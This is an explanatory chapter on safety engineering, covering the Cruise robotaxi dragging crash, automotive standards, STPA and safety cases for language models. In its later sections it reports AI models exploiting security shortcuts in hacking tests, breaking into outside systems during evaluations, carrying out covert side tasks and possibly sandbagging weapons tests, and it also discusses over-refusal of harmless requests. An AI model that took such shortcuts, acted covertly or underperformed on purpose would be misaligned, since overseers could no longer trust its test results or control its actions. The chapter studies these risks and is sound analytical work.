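It makes sense to get a damaged car out of traffic, because another driver may run into it or it may hold up an ambulance. Koopman (2024) reports in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis that blocked roads or disrupted their work. He suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over in response to such criticism, though the investigators gave no reason beyond reaching a minimal risk condition.

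The manoeuvre, like the reinforced cockpit door, had a target risk and a countervailing risk. It reduced the risk to people in the traffic behind and increased the risk to anyone under the car. The door's designers had to choose which danger mattered more, because a door that keeps out a hijacker can also keep out the captain. Cruise could have avoided most of the conflict between the two risks by having the car wait until somebody had looked underneath. The car requested help from Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona, but it set off a twentieth of a second after stopping and was already pulling over by the time an operator connected.

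### Three standards for one car

Carmakers use three international standards to deal with dangers from a car's electronics. Each addresses a different source of danger, so the same injury could fall under any of them:

| Standard | Source of the danger | How a car might drive off with someone underneath |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, functional safety | A malfunction | A faulty controller releases the brakes and starts the motor |
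| ISO 21448, safety of the intended functionality | A function that works as built but is inadequate | The sensors can't see a person close to the bumper |
| ISO/SAE 21434, cybersecurity engineering | An attack | An intruder sends the car a forged command to drive on |

*Functional safety* in ISO 26262 means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. This is much narrower than McDougall's use of the term for software that doesn't harm anyone. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the injuries would be, how often the car is in a situation where the event would be dangerous, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. The ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level* from A to D, with D the most demanding. In the formula R = e × o × u × s, the three ratings correspond roughly to s, e and u. They leave out o, the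 probability that the dangerous event occurs, because the level determines how hard the engineers must work to keep that probability low.

ISO 21448 covers *functional insufficiencies*, such as a sensor that cannot do what the designers need or behaviour that the designers specified wrongly. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Engineers who follow the standard look for conditions that trigger these insufficiencies, and try to reduce both the known dangerous scenarios and those nobody has discovered yet.

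ISO/SAE 21434 starts from assets and possible attackers. Engineers work out what damage an attack could do and how feasible it is, then decide how to treat the risk. The standard uses attack feasibility where the other standards use how often a part fails, much as a threat model replaces a guess about how many attackers will appear.

ISO 21448 is the relevant standard for the Cruise crash. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, and nobody has suggested an attack. Koopman concludes that engineers must account for functional insufficiencies as well as defects in how they build a system. Both kinds of functional insufficiency were present, since the scanners couldn't locate the woman and the rules allowed the car to move when her location was uncertain.

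The map error is harder to classify because a wrong label is a mistake in the data, which could be called a fault. Koopman argues that mapping errors are inevitable, so a car has to be safe despite them. On that view, relying on the map to keep the car still was also an insufficiency.

Cruise could have fully met ISO 26262 and still had this crash. A claim that a car is "functionally safe" gives no assurance about how the car behaves when every part is working.

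### Failure rates for safety functions

The car industry adapted ISO 26262 from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. Under IEC 61508, engineers derive a requirement by identifying a hazardous event, estimating its risk without protection, and comparing that with the tolerable risk. If the risk is too high, they specify a *safety function* to reduce it to a tolerable level. The standard defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event, so engineers must name the event to specify the function.

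Each function also gets a *safety integrity level* (SIL), a target for how rarely it may fail. If the function runs continuously or is needed more than once a year, the SIL limits its dangerous failures per hour. Otherwise, the SIL limits the probability that the function fails when needed.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
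| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

In continuous operation, SIL 2 means one dangerous failure every 1 million to 10 million hours, or about every 114 to 1,140 years.

Suppose the pressure in a factory boiler rises dangerously once every two years, and the boiler will explode unless a valve opens. If the owner tolerates one explosion in 1,000 years, the valve may fail at most once in 500 demands:

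**(1/1,000) / (1/2) = 1/500 = 0.002**

This is in the SIL 2 range. The rating applies to opening the valve against excess pressure. It provides no evidence about whether the boiler might leak carbon monoxide, so calling it a "SIL 2 boiler" would be misleading.

Engineers can estimate how often valves stick and circuits burn out, but they can't do the same for design errors, such as a wrong rule. For these, IEC 61508 prescribes careful development methods instead of a calculation. But even careful developers can correctly build a system whose requirements are wrong. To write better requirements, Cruise needed a method for finding situations in which a working pull-over function does harm.

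### The four steps of STPA

Nancy Leveson, whose reactor program example appeared earlier, developed such a method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She regards safety as a property of a whole system and accidents as the result of inadequate control. Her method, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), therefore looks for harmful commands as well as broken parts. The *STPA Primer* claims that it finds more causes of accidents than older techniques that grew out of reliability theory, including many that involve no failure.

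Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the method into four steps:

1. *Define the purpose.* The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then turn each hazard into a *constraint*, a statement of what the system must do or avoid.
2. *Model the control structure.* They draw who or what gives commands, who or what carries them out, and what information comes back.
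3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to omit it, to give it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too short or too long a time.
4. *Identify loss scenarios.* They work out why each unsafe action might occur, and why the system might fail to carry out a correct command.

"Hazard" has a narrower meaning in STPA than in the ISO/IEC guide. VTT, a Finnish research organization, describes an STPA hazard as a system state that comes before a loss and that designers can eliminate or control. The Nissan's driver was a source of harm but not an STPA hazard, because Cruise couldn't control other drivers. "The car moves while someone is underneath" is an STPA hazard because Cruise could prevent it.

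### Applying STPA to the pull-over

Suppose a team of engineers starts with the requirement **"After a collision, the car must reach a minimal-risk state."** They want to prevent injury to anyone, damage to property, and delays to emergency services. Three states of the car could lead to these losses after a collision:

- The car moves while a person is under it or touching it.
- The car stands where other traffic may hit it.
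- The car blocks an emergency vehicle.

Reversing the hazards gives three constraints: the car must not move with a person underneath, must not stand in a traffic lane, and must not block an ambulance. While the woman was under the car, the car could satisfy the first constraint only by violating the second. The original requirement of "minimal risk" didn't establish which should take priority, because it didn't specify whose risk the car should minimize.

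The team has to decide for itself whether the car should stay still or drive on. Driving on with someone underneath is almost certain to injure that person, whereas stopping in a city traffic lane might cause a collision, and warning lights make one less likely. Staying still should therefore take priority until somebody has established that nobody is under the car.

The next step is to model the control structure. Electronic Design's *Why Current Safety Analysis Methods Fail at Covering Lethal System Designs* stresses that analysts must first decide where the system ends and its environment begins. If the team draws the boundary around the car alone, it can't require anything of the remote operators. Cruise's system in 2023 looked roughly like this:

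| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Information it gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Cruise | Permits and limits on the fleet | Crash reports and meetings |
| Cruise's engineers | The driving software | Rules, maps and updates | Driving records |
| Remote operators | The driving software | Guidance, when the car asks for it | Video, sound and requests for help |
| The driving software | The car | Brake, steer, hold still, pull over | Cameras, laser scanners, wheel speeds |

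The remote operators couldn't steer the car or supervise it continuously. The car also had no safety driver, and Koopman thinks one could have prevented the dragging.

The team now takes the command "pull over" and asks how it could be unsafe:

| Way of going wrong | Example | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The software gives the command | Someone is under the car | The car moves with a person underneath |
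| The software doesn't give it | Nobody is near the car, and it is blocking a fast road | Other traffic may hit the car |
| It gives the command too early | No operator has checked the video yet | The car may move with a person underneath |
| It gives the command too late | An ambulance is already waiting behind | The car blocks an emergency vehicle |
| The car stops pulling over too soon | It is now across two lanes | Other traffic may hit the car |
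| The car continues too long | A wheel is spinning against an obstruction | The car may be dragging a person |

With STPA, the team can ask what happens if someone is under the car before it asks how the person got there. It can therefore fill in the first row without imagining a pedestrian thrown over from the next lane. Koopman reports that Cruise's staff called the events of that night "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" when they first analysed the crash. But a child might also crawl under a parked taxi, or a cyclist might slide under one after a fall. Both are much less strange than what happened on 2 October, and the same precaution would cover all of these cases.

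### Why the software might give the wrong command

In the last step, the team looks for reasons the software might pull over with someone underneath. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a controller as having a *process model*, a stored picture of the situation that it updates from feedback and uses to choose commands. If the picture is wrong, a controller with no broken parts can still give a disastrous command.

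His example is a spacecraft coming in to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, and a sensor registers the vibration as a touchdown. The computer then treats the craft as landed and switches off the engine in mid-air, so the craft crashes. Cruise's software also had a wrong model of its surroundings when it placed the woman beside the car.

The team might write down these scenarios for the pull-over:

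- *Wrong position.* The sensors see only part of the person, and the software places the person beside the car. This happened to Cruise.
- *Lost track.* The software stops tracking a person close to the car and treats the space as empty. Cruise's software did lose track of the woman, although it still responded to the collision as if it had hit a person.
- *Wrong map.* The car is already at the edge of the road, but an error in the map sends it further. This also happened to Cruise.
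- *Right position, wrong rule.* The car really does hit someone with its side. The person falls in front of a rear wheel, and the car pulls over because the rules allow it to move after a side impact.
- *No time to check.* The car asks a remote operator for help but sets off before getting an answer. This happened to Cruise too.

In the fourth scenario, which is the most useful for choosing a remedy, only a different rule would protect the person. Better sensors and a correct map might have prevented the Cruise crash, but they wouldn't help here, because the software has located the impact correctly.

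### Rewriting the requirement

The team could begin by adding the hazard: **"After a collision, the car must not move if a person is under it."** This names the right danger, but the software can follow it only if it detects the person. In the Cruise crash, it would have detected nobody under the car and pulled over, as it did.

A better rule makes staying still the default. Koopman argues that a car shouldn't attempt to move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath, and that a brief wait for remote help is worth the delay to traffic. The team might therefore write:

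**After any collision on a public road in driverless mode, the car must stay still until a remote operator has confirmed that nobody is under it or touching it, so that it injures such a person by moving no more than once in a billion miles.**

This requirement contains all five parts of a safety claim. The system is the car and its remote operators, the asset is anyone under or touching the car, and the hazard is that the car moves. The conditions are a collision, a public road and driverless mode, and the tolerable level is one injury in a billion miles. An engineer can now test the requirement, and a critic can object to any part of it. A critic might ask what the car should do on a railway crossing, where staying still could kill everyone. The team could exclude crossings from the conditions and write a separate requirement for them.

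The car would now stand in traffic more often, so people in the cars behind need a requirement of their own:

**While the car waits after a collision, it must warn approaching traffic with its lights, and a remote operator must respond within ten seconds and call the emergency services if anyone may be hurt.**

The ten seconds are an example, and the team would still need to set a tolerable level for collisions with the waiting car. The call to the emergency services matters because Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors alerted them on 2 October. A bystander called them two minutes after the crash.

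If the car waits for an operator's confirmation before moving, an attacker who could forge that confirmation could make the car drive over a person. The confirmation therefore needs an authentication tag, though its contents don't need to be secret, and ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for road-vehicle cybersecurity, also applies. An attacker who jams the radio can only keep the car where it is.

### Working out the tolerable level

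The team can turn one injury in a billion miles into a target for the safety function. Cruise's fleet had driven over five million miles before this crash, its first to injure a pedestrian. If a car hits a person once in five million miles, the function may fail at most once in 200 such collisions:

**(1/1,000,000,000) / (1/5,000,000) = 1/200 = 0.005**

A single car would need the function far less than once a year, so the on-demand column of the IEC 61508 table applies, and 0.005 is in the SIL 2 range. The calculation is cautious because it assumes every failure injures someone, although most people hit by a car don't end up under it. But an estimate based on one crash is very uncertain. If cars hit people ten times as often, the function must fail no more than once in 2,000 collisions, which is in the SIL 3 range.

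The team could test the function by staging collisions with dummies in many positions. If it really failed once in 200 collisions, the chance that it would pass 600 tests in a row would be

**(199/200)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049**

or slightly under 5%. So 600 tests without a failure would be fairly strong evidence that the function meets the target, provided the staged collisions resemble real ones. Gathering equally strong evidence from ordinary driving would take about three billion miles without an injury of this kind. The choice of dummies and positions matters here as much as it did for air bags, since a team that tested only with people standing upright in front of the car would have missed the woman on the ground.

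After the crash, Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that this problem could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At an assumed average speed of 10 mph, that is once in 1 million to 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour. This is the same range as SIL 2 in continuous operation, but that doesn't make the risk tolerable, because a SIL is a target for one safety function, and engineers choose it after deciding how much harm to accept. A fleet that drove 100 million miles a year could expect one to ten such collisions annually. The invented target of one in a billion miles is 10 to 100 times stricter.

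### What STPA cannot supply

STPA provided none of these numbers, because it finds ways a system could cause a loss without estimating how likely they are. A team that uses it still has to get the tolerable level from regulators, the public or its own judgement. The analysts also choose which losses to consider. If a company lists only injuries to passengers, the method will produce requirements aimed only at protecting passengers.

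The method also doesn't guarantee a complete list of scenarios. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal structure for them, partly to help new practitioners who may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. The structure helps people search, but they still need to know the system well enough to recognize what could go wrong. An analyst who didn't know that the laser scanners lose sight of objects next to the car might never write the scenario in which a person seems to be beside it.

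It's also easy to find the right row in a table after a crash. To test STPA fairly, we would give analysts the design of Cruise's car as it was in September 2023 and see whether they noticed the danger. They probably would, because the command to pull over and the possibility of someone under the car are both obvious once a team has to consider them together. But they might also have listed hundreds of other scenarios, and Cruise would have had to decide which ones to spend money and time on.

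### What changed after the crash

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting on the morning after the crash. Cruise had also told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. The car did stop immediately, but only for a twentieth of a second before moving again. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise kept giving reporters this statement after senior staff had learned that the car had moved again.

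Cruise paused its driverless fleet across the country two days after the suspension. In November it recalled the collision software on 950 cars. According to NHTSA (2023), the defect may cause a car to try to pull over after a crash when it should not. Cruise said that the car would have stayed still on 2 October with the updated software, which was already installed in its supervised test cars.

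That claim is about one crash. Cruise didn't explain in its recall report whether the car would now stay still whenever it might have hit a person, or whether the software had only got better at recognizing someone low on the ground in front of it. The second fix would not remove the danger from a genuine side impact.

Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

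Cruise issued another recall in 2024, this time because its 1,194 cars might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly came up close behind, which could lead to a rear-end collision (Cruise, 2024). That December, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

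## Language models: one safety claim for each hazard

The same language model may help a pupil with homework, repair a bank's software, answer a virologist's questions and talk to somebody who is thinking of suicide, whereas a robotaxi has one job. A *language model* is a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Companies train it further to answer questions and, as an *agent*, to carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. Each use has its own hazards, and Anthropic and OpenAI, two American developers, already assess their models separately for each hazard.

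### Different verdicts on the same model

A developer usually publishes a *system card* with a new model, a document that reports its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, gives a separate result for each danger:

| Hazard | Anthropic's verdict on Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Someone uses it to make a known chemical or biological weapon | Anthropic treats it as able to help |
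| Someone uses it to develop a new kind of weapon | Below the threshold |
| The model acts against its developers' intentions (*misalignment*) | Low risk of catastrophic harm |
| Long conversations about biological weapons | Better than Opus 5 |
| Long conversations about tracking people or influence operations | Worse than Opus 5 |
| It refuses harmless requests | Rarely |

Whether Opus 5.5 is safer than its predecessor depends on the hazard. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it had the best score of any model so far on the company's automated audit of behaviour, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers' versions have, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped with legitimate security work most often, so it may simply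 be more willing to do what users ask.

A safety verdict also depends on what surrounds the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to compute its answers. Fable is for the general public, and its *classifiers*, programs that screen requests and answers, block risky work in biology and hacking. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people can use it directly. A safety claim therefore has to specify the safeguards and the users, whether or not one thinks that safety can belong to a model by itself. On 2 October, Anthropic (2026) published a similar summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, with separate headings for its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards.

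In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI sets two *capability thresholds*, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI that improves itself. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches either threshold. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open new routes.

GPT-6 Astra became OpenAI's first Critical model in September 2026, when it reached that level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

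Astra scored 100% on a test of attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of those flaws had appeared in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did well again, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, where it built complete attacks from flaws it had discovered. OpenAI notes that its published benchmark results reflect the access it gives to approved defenders, which is wider than ordinary customers' access.

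OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing the model's Critical rating (*Safety overview*, 2026). The release was compatible with the rating because the threshold describes what Astra could do in the wrong hands, while OpenAI argued that the safeguards kept the remaining risk low enough to release it.

### A weapons threshold in parts

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, CB-1, contains most of a five-part safety claim once we add the safeguards. These are the parts as Anthropic gives them for Mythos 5.1:

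| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Asset | Anyone whom a weapon "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" could hurt |
| Hazard | Someone makes or obtains a known chemical or biological weapon, and uses it, with significant help from the model |
| Actor | A person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree |
| Conditions | The actor uses the model through Anthropic's service and hasn't stolen the weights |
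| Safeguards | Classifiers that work in real time, checks on who gets an exemption, rewards for people who report weaknesses, a rapid response to new ones, and protection of the weights |
| Evidence | Expert trials and automated tests of the model's biological knowledge |
| Remaining risk | "low, but still not negligible" |

The last row has no number. Anthropic can measure how well a model answers questions about viruses, but nobody has a record of past attacks that could be used to estimate how often such answers would lead to an attack.

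The test scores support the capability half of the claim. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.58 on a multiple-choice virology test with images, on which human experts averaged 0.221. A third test, about evading DNA suppliers' checks, gave a mixed result, and Anthropic doubts that success on it would mean much in a laboratory. The company concludes that the model may have crossed the threshold and treats it as though it had.

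Several of these scores come from an earlier version of the model that Anthropic had not trained to refuse. Testing that version is the right way to find out what the model could contribute to a weapon, but it provides no evidence that the safeguards work. To check the safeguards, testers have to look for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to do what its developers meant to prevent.

The verdict changes with the actor and the weapon. Under CB-2, the question is whether the model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 could not, because it had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement, and tended to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. Biologists who tried it rated its usefulness at a median of 2 out of 4. Two chemists thought it comparable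 to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it zero.

In one exercise, by contrast, a language model seemed to substitute for expertise, although on paper and for a defensive purpose. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who answered said they couldn't have done the task without the model.

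Reviewers at MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with outside groups and to commission independent risk assessments. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected to the threshold itself. The threshold used to cover significant help to people developing novel weapons in general, but now covers only substitution for scarce experts. He is right that the new threshold is harder to reach. Whether scarce experts are the main obstacle is a question about biology, but the new wording could move a model from above the threshold to below it without changing what the model can do.

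A threshold can also leave out the hazard altogether. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to agree on limits to general capability, and to prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They would base the limits on *perplexity*, together with other tests. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N places in a text, its perplexity is

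**exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)**

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives 1/5 has a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity means better prediction in general, so it can be a sign that a model has become more capable, but it doesn't show who is in danger or from what. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. For the first limit, OpenAI suggests asking whether people can still monitor what the model is doing, which relates to a specific danger.

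### Three lists of hazards

Regulators and testers also need a list of dangers, and their lists differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the AI; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign the code must also look for other systemic risks.

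AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has twelve categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, and unqualified medical or legal advice. Testers send a chatbot thousands of prompts and count the answers that break the benchmark's rules.

Britain's AI Safety Institute began with a broad remit covering capabilities usable for good or harm, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. When renaming it the AI Security Institute, the government stressed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

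| Hazard | EU code's four risks | AILuminate | UK institute, 2023 | Renaming announcement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Among non-violent crimes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | No | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Biased answers | No | Only hate | Yes | Excluded as a focus |
| Suicide and self-harm | No | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
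| Refusing harmless requests | No | No | No | No |

The omissions mostly follow from each list's purpose. The EU code deals with society-wide harm, so one person's suicide is outside its four named risks. AILuminate grades answers to single prompts, which can't reveal whether an agent would copy itself to another computer. The British announcement was a statement of priorities, and the institute kept studying autonomous AI and its influence on people.

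Under its published criteria, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. These criteria suit an engineered epidemic but are a poor fit for harms that build up slowly over months of conversation. OpenAI handles persuasion, for example, under other policies. Law also shapes the list, since OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" for the risks defined in the EU's AI Act and a Californian law.

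The bottom row of the table matters to anyone who ranks chatbots by a benchmark like AILuminate. A chatbot that refused every request would be useless, but it would get a perfect score because it would never give a forbidden answer.

### People in distress

A guard against weapons requests doesn't help a user who is thinking of suicide, because nothing in the conversation concerns weapons. The numbers involved are large. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users, so this meant

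**800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000**

people a week. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since many people in distress would presumably talk to whatever was at hand. It measures exposure, the e in the risk formula, and with exposure that high even a low rate of harmful replies affects many people.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family, given him information about methods and offered to help him write a note. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that nothing stopped the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he violated the terms of use by getting around its protections.

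When the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. A safety claim therefore has to state how long a conversation it covers. A test that sends one worrying message and grades one reply can't support a claim about someone who has been writing every night for months.

Defining a harmful reply is also hard. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge its models' answers, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. By those judgements, its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of a deliberately difficult set of conversations about self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version.

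Refusal is often the safe response to a request for a weapon, but it may be cruel to a person in crisis. Anthropic uses both training and product features to try to get Claude to respond to such a person with compassion and point them towards a helpline, a professional or a trusted friend. Anthropic's results also depend on where people use the model. It found that the standing instructions on its own website improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests in general, so a company that builds an app on the same model without those instructions can't rely on results obtained with them.

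### Harmless requests refused

Developers can make a model refuse more often, but it may then refuse more legitimate questions too. The usual measure of this problem, the refusal rate on harmless prompts, is now close to zero. *Section 8*, a summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of 0.06% for that model, down from 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Mythos Preview gave unacceptable answers to more than a quarter of the harmful requests about illegal drugs, compared with under 5% for Opus 4.6.

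But that rate covers only the model's own refusals, and a classifier can still block a request the model would have answered. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's classifiers to block some harmless work "out of an abundance of caution", and to do so more often than Opus 5's. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking work with both harmless and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology.

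False alarms are common even with an accurate classifier, because so few people want a weapon. Suppose users send a million biology questions, of which 100 are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. (The figures are invented.) It then blocks

**100 × 0.99 = 99 dangerous and 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 harmless**

questions, or about 101 harmless ones for each dangerous one. Cutting the false alarms by 85% would still leave 1,500 of them. The published 85% also doesn't tell us how many dangerous questions the looser safeguards now let through, and a reader would need both numbers to judge the change.

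Safeguards against misuse create a countervailing risk of wrongful refusals. Such a refusal can endanger people if the person refused is trying to develop a vaccine or to find a flaw in a hospital's network before a criminal does. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI expects the new safeguards to hinder defenders more than it would like. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that a false alarm can stop work unrelated to security.

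Both companies try to avoid the trade-off by checking who is asking. OpenAI gives approved defenders wider access, and Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model but lets biologists apply for an exemption. Vetting pushes out what Wiener called the risk protection frontier, since verified biologists can get answers that anonymous strangers can't. It does less for an unvetted student or small hospital, and it gives attackers a reason to steal a biologist's account.

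### Actions nobody asked for

All these guards respond to what a user asks. An agent can also do damage during a harmless task if it bypasses a restriction blocking it. OpenAI treats this as a separate way Astra could cause harm and has specific safeguards for it, including software that monitors the model's written reasoning and actions and can stop it.

OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and left tempting shortcuts in the surrounding security systems to see whether the models would use them. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the shortcuts in 56% of the runs that imitated the original exercise, and GPT-6.1 Astra never did. Both ran without the protections that customers' versions have. Astra's result covers only the version OpenAI tested, so a later version needs its own evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives Astra as an example of a model the company holds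 back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

Testing is also hazardous. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organizations during evaluations of their hacking ability. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the alignment risk of Anthropic's most capable public model as very low. By September, Anthropic had raised the rating to low, citing the incidents as the reason it was less certain.

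OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a further problem with a model built for very long tasks. Like the toy with poisonous paint, the model had passed every test anyone had thought of, but during limited use inside the company it failed in ways that none of those tests had captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

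According to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

### The top claim of a safety case

A safety case for an AI system starts with a general claim and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk". That phrase doesn't specify the hazard or how much risk is acceptable, so the narrower claims have to specify both.

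Researchers at the British institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, published a template for such an argument about hacking in 2024. Its top claim is roughly that the model lacks any capability that would pose an unacceptable cyber risk in its intended use. The argument then has four stages:

1. List the ways in which the model could contribute to serious cyber harm, such as helping an unskilled person attack a power company.
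2. For each one, choose *proxy tasks*, test exercises that a model would have to manage if it could do the real thing.
3. Specify how to run the tests, with tools and prompts that give the model a fair chance to succeed.
4. Show that it fails.

This is an *inability argument*. It doesn't rely on safeguards, because a model that can't write an attack is harmless in that respect even if a criminal steals it. But if the list in the first stage omits a kind of attack, the top claim may be false even when every test result is correct.

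An argument from inability also stops working as models become more capable. OpenAI couldn't have used it for Astra, which passed the kind of test a model must fail for the argument to hold, so it had to argue from safeguards instead. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic argues from inability for novel weapons and from safeguards for known ones, so theft of the weights would undermine the second argument but not the first.

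Arguing that a model is safe against misalignment takes a longer chain of claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight main ones, including that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm. The seventh, that the analysis of threats is itself sufficient, makes explicit the assumption on which the cyber template's first stage depends. The claim about covert action is harder to support for new models. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among its most capable models at carrying out secret side tasks without detection, though it judged that this did not raise the overall risk.

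OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes to begin earlier. It calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any leading-edge run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. OpenAI admits that safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power are still an aspiration.

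OpenAI's guidelines mostly address one hazard, a model that misbehaves during training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures such as not rewarding a model that cheats, attacking one's own test environments to find gaps, and keeping records that nobody can alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review each case, any of whom could veto the run, and that training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alarm in time.

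The guidelines don't cover the model's use after training, inside or outside the company. A sound argument that a training run is safe might therefore rely on the computers having no internet connection, which offers no protection once customers connect the model to their email. So OpenAI holds a new review at each stage and relies more on the model's own behaviour as its access grows.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes how AI researchers have borrowed safety cases and argues that they should learn more from industries that have used them for decades. Its worked example combines two dangers: a model that deceives its developers and one that can help with weapons of mass destruction. Studying the two together makes sense because a model that deliberately did badly on a weapons test would make the argument that it can't help with such weapons look stronger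 than it was.

### STPA for an AI agent

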